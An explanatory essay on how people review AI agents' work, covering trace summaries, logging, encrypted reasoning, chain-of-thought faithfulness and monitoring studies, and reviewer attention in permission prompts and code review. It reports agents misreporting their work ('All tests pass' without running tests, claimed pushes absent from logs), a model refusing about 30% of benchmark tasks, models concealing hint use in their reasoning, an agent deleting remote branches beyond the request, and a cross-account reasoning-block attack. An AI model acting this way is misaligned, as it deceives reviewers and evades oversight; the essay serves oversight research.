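# Reviewing AI agents through adjustable levels of detail: summaries, full traces and the movement between them

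## What a reviewer has to decide, and what there is to read

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. When a user asks for something, such as a bug fix or a price comparison, the agent works in a loop, writing some reasoning, taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. The loop can run for minutes or days. Afterwards, and sometimes during the run, a person called the reviewer has to decide whether to approve an action, accept the work, correct it or investigate it. The reviewer was often busy with something else while the agent worked.

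The software around an agent can save everything that happens in the loop. The full record of one run is called its trace, and traces have grown too long for anyone to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a trace-reading tool from the UK AI Security Institute, examines a run in which an agent received a research brief and had to produce a finished machine-learning paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and deployed sub-agents 79 times. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and 89% of them came from the sub-agents. By the common rule of thumb of three words to four tokens, the whole run comes to almost ten million words, or about 650 hours of reading.

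One response is an interface with adjustable levels of detail. The reviewer starts from a short summary and can open any part of it to see more detailed levels, down to the original record. Opening one level to reach the next is called a drill-down. The design does not settle where reviewers will look, what the summaries omit, or when to trust a summary that a model wrote.

### What a trace contains

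Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trace as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. These parts come from different sources, which matters to a reviewer. Software records the action log, which contains commands, files, pages, results and times, plus screenshots if the agent used a screen. The model writes the raw reasoning for itself before it acts or answers. Some products instead show a summary of the reasoning, which a model also writes.

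Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, make the same distinction between the records of coding agents. The agent writes a plan beforehand and a self-report afterwards, usually its final message to the user. It does not write the log, so a reader can check the plan and the self-report against the log.

A trace does not include the state of the world after the run, which Anthropic's guide calls the outcome, so even a complete trace may not answer the reviewer's main question. In the guide's example, an agent ends its run by saying that it has booked a flight, but the flight is booked only if the reservation is in the database.

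### Twelve reviewers and three tasks

Long traces are hard to review, but people also miss errors in short ones. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three user studies on how people check an agent's work. They first ran a formative study to find problems before designing a solution, then compared three summary designs and tested a new interface.

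The agent in the formative study was Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen that already has several levels of detail. A side panel lists the user's sessions and shows whether the agent needs input in each one. Within a session, the user edits and accepts a plan, and each plan step then becomes a banner with the agent's actions beneath it. A progress bar counts completed steps. When a step ends, its banner collapses to a summary of those actions. An icon beside each action leads to the matching screenshot, and the final answer appears at the end. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call this display a trace, a narrower use of the word than Anthropic's.

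Twelve employees of a large technology firm each took part in a one-hour, in-person session. All were familiar with agents, but none had used Magentic-UI. After a demonstration and a practice run, each participant started three set tasks at once while thinking aloud, then ran a task of their own and was interviewed. The researchers had written set tasks that sometimes led the agent into errors, so the failure counts do not estimate how often agents fail in general. The counts also cover only completed attempts, excluding runs that hit the time limit or a technical fault.

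The easiest task was to add a Hawaiian pizza from the restaurant TangleTown to an online cart. One of nine attempts went wrong. In that attempt, the participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries, and the log showed three items being added to the cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

For the next task, the agent had to find all the tuna appetizers on the recipe site JustOneCookbook and save them to a file in alphabetical order. Five of ten attempts were plainly wrong, mostly because the agent never scrolled to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was in view. One attempt gave the correct list. Three produced reasonable lists in a way the researchers had not foreseen, but the lists were incomplete. In the remaining attempt, the participant saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and considered that good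 enough.

The last task was to calculate how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, if they visited four times in a year. Ten of twelve completed attempts were wrong. The most common fault, in six runs, was that the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants in those runs noticed, but none of the three arrived at the correct answer.

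The score of ten out of twelve is also generous, because the researchers counted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else. Ticket prices at the aquarium vary by day, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted the average, one the maximum and one weekend prices only. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two participants caught this, one because Magentic-UI flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

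How people checked the agent's work helps explain what they missed. Nine of the twelve found the reasoning text, screenshots or plans verbose, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful. Four concentrated on the final result, and another four looked further only if something in the output seemed unlikely or incorrect. A plausible estimate of a child's ticket price would give them no reason to look further. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent had left the aquarium's official website.

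This was a small study at one company, with no comparison group and a prototype from 2025. Newer agents would probably find the youth price more often. But half of the people whose agent had guessed a number did not notice the guess, even though they had access to the steps and screenshots. A better agent does not by itself make people more likely to notice a guess.

### The aquarium run at four levels

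The correct answer has a simple form. Let *a* be the adult ticket price, *y* the youth price and *M* the price of the membership. Youth pricing covers ages 4 to 12 and younger children enter free, according to Seattle Aquarium's *Plan Your Visit*, so only the five-year-old needs a youth ticket:

savings = 4 × (2*a* + *y*) − *M*

Every dollar of error in the youth price moves the answer by four dollars. An error in the adult price moves it by eight.

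The table shows how such a run could look at four levels. The wording is invented, and so are the ticket prices of $40 for an adult and an estimated $30 for the child. The $249 price for a family membership comes from Seattle Aquarium's *Membership* page in November 2026, which was after the study.

| Level of detail | What the reviewer reads | The estimated price |
|---|---|---|
| Status line | Finished. No input needed. | Absent |
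| Summary | Day tickets for four visits cost $440. A family membership costs $249, so you save $191. | Absent as a figure, but part of the $440 |
| Step list | Opened ticket page. Found adult price, $40. Youth price not found; used $30 as an estimate. Opened membership page. Calculated savings. | Visible, in one line among many |
| Original record | Page contents, screenshots, the code for the sum, and the raw reasoning in which the agent settles on $30 | Visible, along with the pages where the agent looked and found no youth price |

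If the real youth price were $25, the saving would be $171, and a reviewer could not tell from the summary that its figure was wrong. The step list exposes the mistake only because the invented list includes a line about the guess. A list that software built from the action log alone would omit that line, because estimating a number is not a tool call. It would contain two page visits and a calculation that used $30 without a source. The reviewer would have to notice that the source was missing, which is harder than reading a line about the guess.

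Adding the three words "youth price estimated" to the summary would solve this case, but whoever writes the summary has to know which choice to mention, and this short run has several candidates. The Seattle Aquarium sets ticket prices by date, so "daily tickets" has no single price. The aquarium also tells visitors that adults with photo ID showing a Washington address qualify for a separate resident price. The choice of membership is open too, because the aquarium sells a $149 membership for two adults that lets them bring up to two guests at half price. With the invented ticket prices, it would save this family $40 more than the family membership. A summary that listed every such choice would soon be as long as the step list.

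The basic conflict in reviewing agents is that a list detailed enough to show the error is too long for people to read carefully, while a summary short enough to read can leave the error out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues draw much the same conclusion from their studies, and suggest keeping the detail and helping people navigate it instead of searching for one correct length.

### Four review jobs

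How much the conflict hurts depends on what the reviewer has to decide.

To approve the next action, a reviewer needs only a small part of the trace, but needs it in full detail. The agent pauses, and the reviewer either lets it continue or stops it. Magentic-UI's developers rate each type of action by how reversible it is. The agent scrolls a page without asking, but always asks before it uploads a file. For cases in between, such as clicking a button, a separate model judges whether the user should decide. The reviewer then needs to see the exact item, amount, recipient and page, because a description of the action may differ from what the software will do. In the pizza task, checking the cart would have shown what the log got wrong. Some earlier steps also help. Four participants in the formative study wanted to be able to propose an alternative at this point, as well as accept or reject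 the action, and that requires knowing what the agent was trying to do.

When reviewers decide whether to accept finished work, as in the aquarium job, they need to know whether they can rely on the result. A summary is a good place to start if it states the assumptions behind the result and links each important claim to the step that supports it. Agents' self-reports often fall short of this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and the median self-report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session.

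Much of that gap is inevitable, since a report covering every action would be as long as the log. The unsupported claims are more worrying. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log showed that it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. In another it reported pushing changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log had no such command. A reviewer also can't treat a thin report as a warning sign, because reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. To check a claim like "all tests pass", the reviewer needs to find the command that ran the tests, or learn that there was none.

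A reviewer needs the original record to find the cause of a known fault, for example when the family knows that $191 is wrong and wants to find where the error entered. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. Twenty-two graduate students searched them for the root error, the earliest step that introduced a decisive mistake the agent never repaired. The root error came a median of 48 steps before the end of the run, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed it.

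One of their cases closely resembles the aquarium run. A travel-planning agent mistook the price of one night's lodging for the price of two. In later checks, it corrected a separate mistake in the food and activity budget but didn't change the lodging total. A reviewer who read only the last part of that run would find a budget that the agent had checked and corrected but that still contained the wrong lodging price.

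The students worked in a way that adjustable detail is meant to support. A model gave them factual summaries of the activity to help them find their way, but they had to base every label on the original record. The task was still difficult: when two students marked the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Some of that disagreement may arise because a long failure does not always have one obvious beginning.

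When there are many runs to audit, nobody can read even the summaries one by one. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives an idea of the scale. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents across benchmarks, compiled 21,730 runs. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute used automated analysis to audit 6,390 transcripts. Among other things, they found that one model had used the submission tool to refuse roughly 30% of its tasks, which a pass rate alone does not distinguish from failed attempts.

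For this job the reviewer needs a status or a few labels for every run, and the full record for a small number of them. OpenAI demonstrates the procedure in a developer guide, using simulated car orders. Software condenses each trace into a compact document and groups the documents into recurring patterns, and a person then opens individual traces from a pattern that matters. In the aquarium task, this could reveal that an agent habitually fills in missing prices with estimates, which no single run would establish, but only if the compact documents still mention the estimates. Tests of BenchGuard, an automated tool that looks for flaws in benchmarks, provide some evidence of how condensing traces affects a review. On one scientific benchmark, adding full agent transcripts raised the share of flaws that a model found from 83.3% to 91.7%. On another, where only summaries of the transcripts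 were available, the gain was inconsistent.

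## Keeping a record that can be opened later

In any of the four review jobs, a reviewer may need to consult the original record, but can open only what somebody saved. Much of the record is hard to recover once the run is over, because web pages change and agents overwrite files. The companies behind the leading models return at most a summary of the reasoning, and often only if the developer asked for one in advance.

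### What to save during a run

For every action, the software should store the tool, the exact input, the exact result, the time, and which agent or sub-agent made the call. The result takes the most care because its source may change. If the log of the aquarium run held only the address of the ticket page, a reviewer who opened it a month later might find different prices, or a youth price that was missing when the agent visited. A saved copy of the page shows what the agent saw. Files need saved copies too, because an agent may read a file at step 10 and rewrite it at step 20.

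The record also needs the user's instructions, the name and settings of the model, and each approval or correction a person gave. Without the instructions, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent picked the family membership itself or the user asked for it.

An agent with a command line can often edit files on the computer where it works, including a log stored there. A separate system that receives each entry and accepts additions but no changes protects the log from such edits. Full results may contain passwords and customer data, so someone has to decide who may open them.

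Each layer of such a record is evidence of something different. An action log shows what the agent did, but not why it did so or whether it used the result. Raw reasoning can show guesses and options that the agent dropped. A reasoning summary shows only how a model interpreted that text, and a self-report shows only what the agent told the user.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return

Developers usually access these three companies' models through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive responses. As of late 2026, none of the companies' standard APIs returns raw reasoning in readable form.

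Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* explains that any reasoning text a developer receives is a summary written by a different model from the one doing the task. The task model never receives the summary, so the agent cannot correct mistakes in it. On recent models, the API omits the summary unless the developer requests it.

Several of Anthropic's models can also report their own progress during a run. Before a tool call, the model can write a short note for the person watching on what it just found and what it will do next. The developer receives a summary of the note, usually a sentence or two, while the model keeps the full version. Models write fewer of these notes in long chains of tool calls, where a reviewer would need them most.

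OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning either. Developers can request a summary, but for the latest models they may first have to verify their organization. OpenAI's documentation says a "summarizer" produces the summaries but does not explain what that is. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the Gemini API returns only the final output by default, and developers can turn summaries on. Even then, some steps have no summary, for instance when the model reasoned very little.

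Product labels can mislead. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says that users of Agent Studio, a tool for building and testing prompts, can view "the full thinking process", but later on the same page it says that the panel contains a summary.

| Company | Readable reasoning | If the developer requests nothing | Who writes the summary | Raw reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summary | Empty field on recent models | A different model | Encrypted copy |
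| OpenAI | Summary | No summary | An unspecified "summarizer" | Hidden; encrypted copy if OpenAI does not store the conversation |
| Google | Summary | No summary through the API | The thinking model, by Google's wording | Encrypted signature |

The summary comes with the response only if it is requested, so planning the record includes deciding whether to request it. A team that keeps the default may find out only after something goes wrong that its files contain no readable reasoning.

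The original reasoning text is harder to get. An older Anthropic page, *extended thinking*, told customers to contact the sales team in the "rare cases" where they needed full output from Claude 4 models. The current page doesn't offer this option, and it warns that several models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Teams that run an open-weight model on their own computers can save the full text, though the best of those models are some months behind the leading ones.

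The companies withhold the text because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept both reasons but propose giving qualified outside parties access to raw reasoning and to relevant details of the model's design. That would help people who evaluate models, but not the family with the aquarium tickets or a company investigating what its own agent did.

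### The encrypted blocks in session files

Patrick McCanna encountered these rules when he inspected files that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had saved on his computer. McCanna (2026) reports in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that the entries for the model's reasoning contained a signature about 600 characters long but no text. He could still record the inputs, outputs and actions, but he warned readers to be aware of the missing reasoning text before promising anyone an audit trail.

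In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) worked out what encrypted reasoning blocks are and why companies send them. Many API conversations leave nothing on the company's server between requests, so the developer's software keeps the history and sends it back each time. For the model to continue from its earlier reasoning, the history has to include that reasoning. Encryption lets the developer store and return it without being able to read or change it. When Green altered any of the encrypted text, the API returned an error.

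In an audit trail, an encrypted reasoning block shows that the model reasoned at a certain point, and its length roughly indicates how much. Only someone with the company's key can read the content. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the blocks in their documentation as a way to continue a conversation, and neither says that an investigator can ask it to decrypt them.

Teams should still keep the blocks unchanged. A reviewer can then ask the agent a follow-up question while its earlier reasoning is available to the model. Each block works only with certain models, though, so it may become useless when the company retires them. For example, no other Anthropic model can read blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's reasoning does not carry over from one model family to another.

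Green also found in May 2026 that he could move a block from one customer's account to another. In one test, a social security number that a model had reasoned about appeared in a new session on a different account. In August, Green added that a group of European researchers had turned the idea into a working attack. The companies' rules are now tighter. Blocks from Anthropic's newest models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, and OpenAI's API removes reasoning that arrives from another organization.

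Another of these rules could help an auditor by accident. On recent models, both companies check whether someone has changed the conversation before a block. If someone edits an earlier tool result, Anthropic's API can reject the request, and OpenAI's drops the reasoning that follows the edit. But deleting whole items does not trigger OpenAI's check, so the action log needs its own protection, because a record could pass with steps missing.

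### Ranking the layers as evidence

Financial auditors have long had to decide how much weight to give records they did not make. Two standards give much the same general rules: ISA 500 (the international standard on audit evidence) and AS 1105 (from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of public companies in the United States). Evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is more reliable than evidence from inside the company. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence that reaches them through someone else, so watching an employee carry out a check is better than asking whether it happened. Original documents are more reliable than copies, and the reliability of a converted document depends on the controls over its conversion. Good controls also make a company's internal records more reliable.

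If we compare the agent to a company under audit, its self-report ranks last as evidence because it is an insider's account of its own work, written afterward. Both standards warn auditors against relying only on answers from company staff, and a reviewer should be just as cautious about an agent's claim that "all tests pass."

A reasoning summary is a rewritten version of the agent's reasoning, and the reviewer cannot check how it was rewritten. The raw reasoning is the original, but it still comes from the agent under review. The action log is more reliable than either because ordinary software writes it, provided that the agent cannot edit it. Evidence the reviewer obtains directly, for example by opening the shopping cart or running the tests again, is more reliable still.

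The log mixes sources of different quality. The ticket page in the aquarium run comes from the aquarium. If the agent had written "youth price: $30" in a notes file and opened the file ten steps later, the log would contain that figure as the result of a tool call, as if the agent had found it. A careful reviewer would trace the figure back to the step where it first appeared and check who supplied it.

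The ranking also covers only reliability, but both standards require evidence to be relevant too. The log is reliable but contains little about whether the agent guessed the child's price, while one line of the less reliable reasoning text answers that question. A reviewer who always preferred the higher-ranked layer would miss that line. Interfaces should therefore keep the layers separate and label who wrote each one.

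The comparison with auditing also fails when a reviewer wants to question the agent. An auditor can interview an employee who remembers the decision, but a model questioned later composes its answer from the text in its input, which may not include its earlier reasoning. The answer is a new self-report and can be plausible without being based on any memory of the decision.

The rule about originals is the hardest to apply to raw reasoning. An original invoice is good evidence of a sale because businesses issue invoices when they sell things. Raw reasoning is the original of the summary, but it has no such settled connection to the computation inside the model. Researchers have to test whether it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

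### How far the raw reasoning can be relied on

Reasoning faithfulness is how closely a model's raw reasoning matches what drove its output. Nobody can yet directly observe what drives the output, so in most experiments researchers set up a case where they know one of the causes. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

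In 2025, Anthropic ran this experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, using multiple-choice questions. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group that included the unauthorized-access hint, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

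Reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer, so length was not a sign of honesty. Training Claude to make more use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems at first increased how often it disclosed using the hint, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, and in most test settings they admitted it less than 2% of the time. Often they argued for the wrong answer instead.

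A sensible argument in the raw reasoning is therefore weak evidence for a reviewer that nothing else influenced the result. But the models could answer these quiz questions without much reasoning, and Anthropic suggested that harder tasks might make them write out more of their actual reasoning.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, tested that possibility later in 2025. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* describes raw reasoning as a scratchpad for work the model cannot do in one go. On this view, the text should be most informative when the model needs it. METR gave models math problems that they could not solve and whose answers they could not easily guess, along with clues that ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles that took several steps to work out. A model that answered correctly must therefore have used the clue.

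METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, and found three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Even those three may have been labelling errors. METR also had a second model judge whether the first had used a clue, showing it the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue. The second model caught 99.3% of the cases in which a clue was used and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without one. It did nearly as well on simple clues that the first model often didn't mention in its reasoning.

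Much of the gap between the two results comes from what the researchers counted as faithful. METR accepted reasoning that showed every major step, even if the model hid where the steps came from. In one METR example, a model works through the sum in the clue but writes that it saw the numbers in a dream. This is faithful in METR's relaxed sense but not by Anthropic's measure. By the stricter measure, models in METR's own tests were unreliable even on complex clues. The steps may be enough for a safety researcher looking for a hidden plan, but a reviewer who wants to know where the $30 came from also needs the source.

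Even with detection rates this high, most alarms can be false when hidden influences are rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 contain one, a detector with METR's error rates would catch all or nearly all of them but also raise about 38 false alarms, leaving a person to sort through nearly 50 runs. METR's detector was also looking for a known target, a borrowed answer to a mathematics problem.

Other tests make detection even easier. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), the monitor has to judge whether a hint influenced an answer, even if the model never admits it. But along with the reasoning, the monitor receives the correct answer, which someone reviewing an agent's work rarely has.

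The newest experiments question whether needing the reasoning is enough. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models from the open Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families difficult tasks, including the diagnosis of thyroid disease from patient records. They compared how often a model reached the correct diagnosis with a detail such as the patient's sex in the record (*p*₁) and without it (*p*₀). The share of correct answers that the detail must have influenced is at least

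*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

If a model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, then *R* is 20%, and faithful reasoning should name the detail as an influence in at least 20% of the correct answers. To make sure that the reasoning was necessary, the researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without reasoning. Even in these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either.

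Both findings can be true. A model may need written reasoning to convert laboratory values into familiar units, while the patient's sex may change the diagnosis in a single step that needs no writing. METR's complex clues took several steps to decipher. Bürger and colleagues suggest that written reasoning becomes a dependable guide to an influence when the influence itself takes a long enough stretch of dedicated work. In the aquarium run, a reviewer could then expect to find the multiplication and the search for a youth price in the text, but a tendency to pick round numbers could shape the estimate without appearing there. The method also gives a rate over many answers, so it cannot establish whether a detail influenced a particular answer, which is usually what a reviewer wants to know.

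Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and give reasoning to support each answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models can keep writing after they have settled on an answer. A reviewer could mistake this later text for the point at which the model decided.

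METR's reassuring result holds for reasoning that the model needs, and the latest models need less written reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Davies and Bearman collect this statement and similar ones from Anthropic and Google. Google called the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than that of past models, though still legible and informative. The companies base these statements mainly on private tests, which outsiders cannot easily repeat or use to compare companies.

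Raw reasoning is still worth keeping wherever a team can get it. OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, had the monitor been running. A reviewer can take an admission in the reasoning seriously, such as a line in which the agent decides to estimate a price, but the lack of an admission is little proof that the agent did nothing wrong. It is safer to trace an important number to a source in the action log, regardless of how the reasoning explains it.

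### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logged events must help people identify risks, monitor the system's operation and track its performance after release. High-risk systems include those that employers use to screen job applicants and those that banks use to assess creditworthiness. An agent that compares ticket prices would normally fall outside these rules.

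Articles 19 and 26 require the provider of such a system and the organization using it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. None of the three articles mentions a model's reasoning text. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments agreed that year, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

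The minimum retention period is six months. The period also has to suit the system's purpose, and a rejected applicant may take more than six months to bring a complaint.

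## Finding out where reviewers look

A complete, protected record is useful only if reviewers open the part that matters. Before deciding what an interface should show first, a designer needs to know where people look and when they stop. Much of the evidence comes from two related activities: answering an agent's permission prompts, and code review, in which programmers check a change before it enters the shared code.

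### One dangerous command

A permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse a single command, is about the smallest thing an agent's user reviews. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people answer these prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

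Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) caught the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With this many testers, chance alone would shift the overall rate by only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how well the rate applies to ordinary use. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. A developer with a real database at stake might look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which gave them a reason to be more careful than usual, and the planted command was easier to recognize than many real mistakes. For example, Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, when the user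 may have meant only the local copies. A user who had just asked for a cleanup could easily approve that command.

The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one swapped command, so the two figures come from different people and don't track the same people as they tired. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the swap was random. If it was not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

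Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. A low human score supports that decision, and the company advertises that agents get more done when they stop less often. Its earlier post had reported a worse result for the automated check, which at that time missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic's interest does not make the human figure wrong, but the figure describes people answering a stream of prompts during other work, not someone examining one important action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

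### Approved prompts, rejected plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. When the agent presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%.

A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless, so the first figure doesn't prove that nobody reads the prompts. The experiment is more informative because the researchers knew the right answer. Like the first figure, the figure for plans is hard to interpret, since a user may reject a sound plan in favor of another approach.

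Still, users reject four plans in ten, 13 times the rate for prompts, and they could hardly do that without reading many of the plans. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, when changing it is easy. A prompt covers a single command, and a developer may see dozens or hundreds in a day. The comparison suggests that people put more effort into judging a meaningful unit of work than a fragment of one, but plans and prompts differ in too many ways to prove it.

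Some users stop looking altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The approval rate excludes these sessions, so it doesn't reflect users who have given up on prompts.

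Repetition may affect the review of larger units too. A pull request is a set of edits to one or more files that someone else usually reviews before it joins the main code. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in the first seven months of 2025. On average, they approved 30.5% in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last.

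These reviewers' comments did not become measurably less varied, technical or constructive over the same period, so a manager who read them for signs of fatigue would probably find none. Approval rose overall, but 28% of the reviewers became less approving. Nobody knew which of the pull requests deserved approval, so the rise could reflect fading attention or justified trust. The agents may have improved during those months, or the reviewers may have learned to use them better.

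### Position in a list

Common code review tools, including GitHub's, list changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied whether this order matters, first by examining 219,476 pull requests from popular Java projects. Files nearer the top received more comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines and for whether a file contained tests, since test files tend to be listed later and attract fewer comments.

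They then ran an experiment in which 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a planted error. The researchers swapped the positions of these two files by renaming them, so that half the participants saw each error first and the rest saw it last.

One error was a wrong boundary. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a discount, but the code left out level 2. When the file was first, 34 of 56 participants found the error, and when it was last, 18 of 50 did. The ratio of the odds is

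(18 / 32) / (34 / 22) = 0.36

The detection rate fell from 61% to 36%. The study's headline figure for this drop is 64% lower odds, which makes the difference seem larger to most readers.

For the other error, a missing line that doubled the shipping cost for British customers, the rates were 52% in first place and 43% in last, a difference that could easily be chance. So position does not affect all errors equally. Perhaps the missing line stands out to anyone who glances at the code, while the boundary error is visible only to someone who compares the code with the description above it.

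Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. When asked about each error, more than 70% said file position had not influenced their success. Measuring where reviewers look is therefore more reliable than asking them.

Finished projects give much weaker evidence that position matters. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests and counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it was a bug fix. The rate was 56.7% for files listed first and 61.5% for files listed thirtieth. The effect size is close to zero by the usual measures. The method is crude because a later fix may be unrelated to what the reviewer missed, and because alphabetical order mixes the effect of position with the effect of file type. The experiment is better evidence that position can matter, but the field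 data give no reason to expect a large effect on the quality of a whole project.

A trace lists steps in time order by default. If reviewers of traces behave like reviewers of code, they will pay more attention to the early steps in a long list, whether or not those steps contain the important decisions. A designer can change the order. *Not One to Rule Them All*, a 2025 paper on the order of files in review, describes a test with 29 expert reviewers in which a model ordered the files by how much attention they seemed to need. The reviewers wrote 23% more comments than with alphabetical order and were somewhat better at identifying the files that needed work.

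### The size of what people judge

Reviewers are also less likely to comment on any given file as a pull request grows. Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file lowered the odds of a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate held throughout, going from 5 files to 20 would cut the odds to about a quarter of what they were.

The smallest unit may not be the safest. In the same data, more than 60% of files in changes of two or three files later needed a bug fix, compared with 35.1% in changes of ten files and over 59% in changes of more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that reviewers lack the context to judge a tiny change and cannot keep all of a huge one in mind. They warn against treating ten files as a target. The overall relationship is weak, and small changes may differ from large ones in other ways, such as including hurried repairs to already fragile code. But their explanation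 fits the permission prompts, which show a single command with very little context, and a single step of a trace can have the same problem.

AI agents make the size problem worse because they write so much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 analysis of open-source AI projects, found that by June 2026 human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others. Part of the fall could come from longer changes, since the rate drops if reviewers write the same number of comments on more code. Either way, reviewers comment on a smaller share of what they approve. The decline in both groups suggests that the cause is broader than leniency towards AI-written code, although some pull requests in the second group may contain AI use that the researchers could not detect.

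When people do discuss AI-generated code, the discussion can be longer than for human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it. A few changes can get long discussions while many are barely examined, so an average over all reviews may describe neither group.

A lack of comments is also hard to interpret. It can mean that the reviewer found nothing wrong, did not look, or saw enough at a glance to reject the whole pull request. *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, a 2026 paper on agents' pull requests, cites a study by Hindi and colleagues in which most rejected pull requests were closed without any comment on the code.

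### What eye trackers add

Eye trackers measure attention more directly than comments do. They record fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations.

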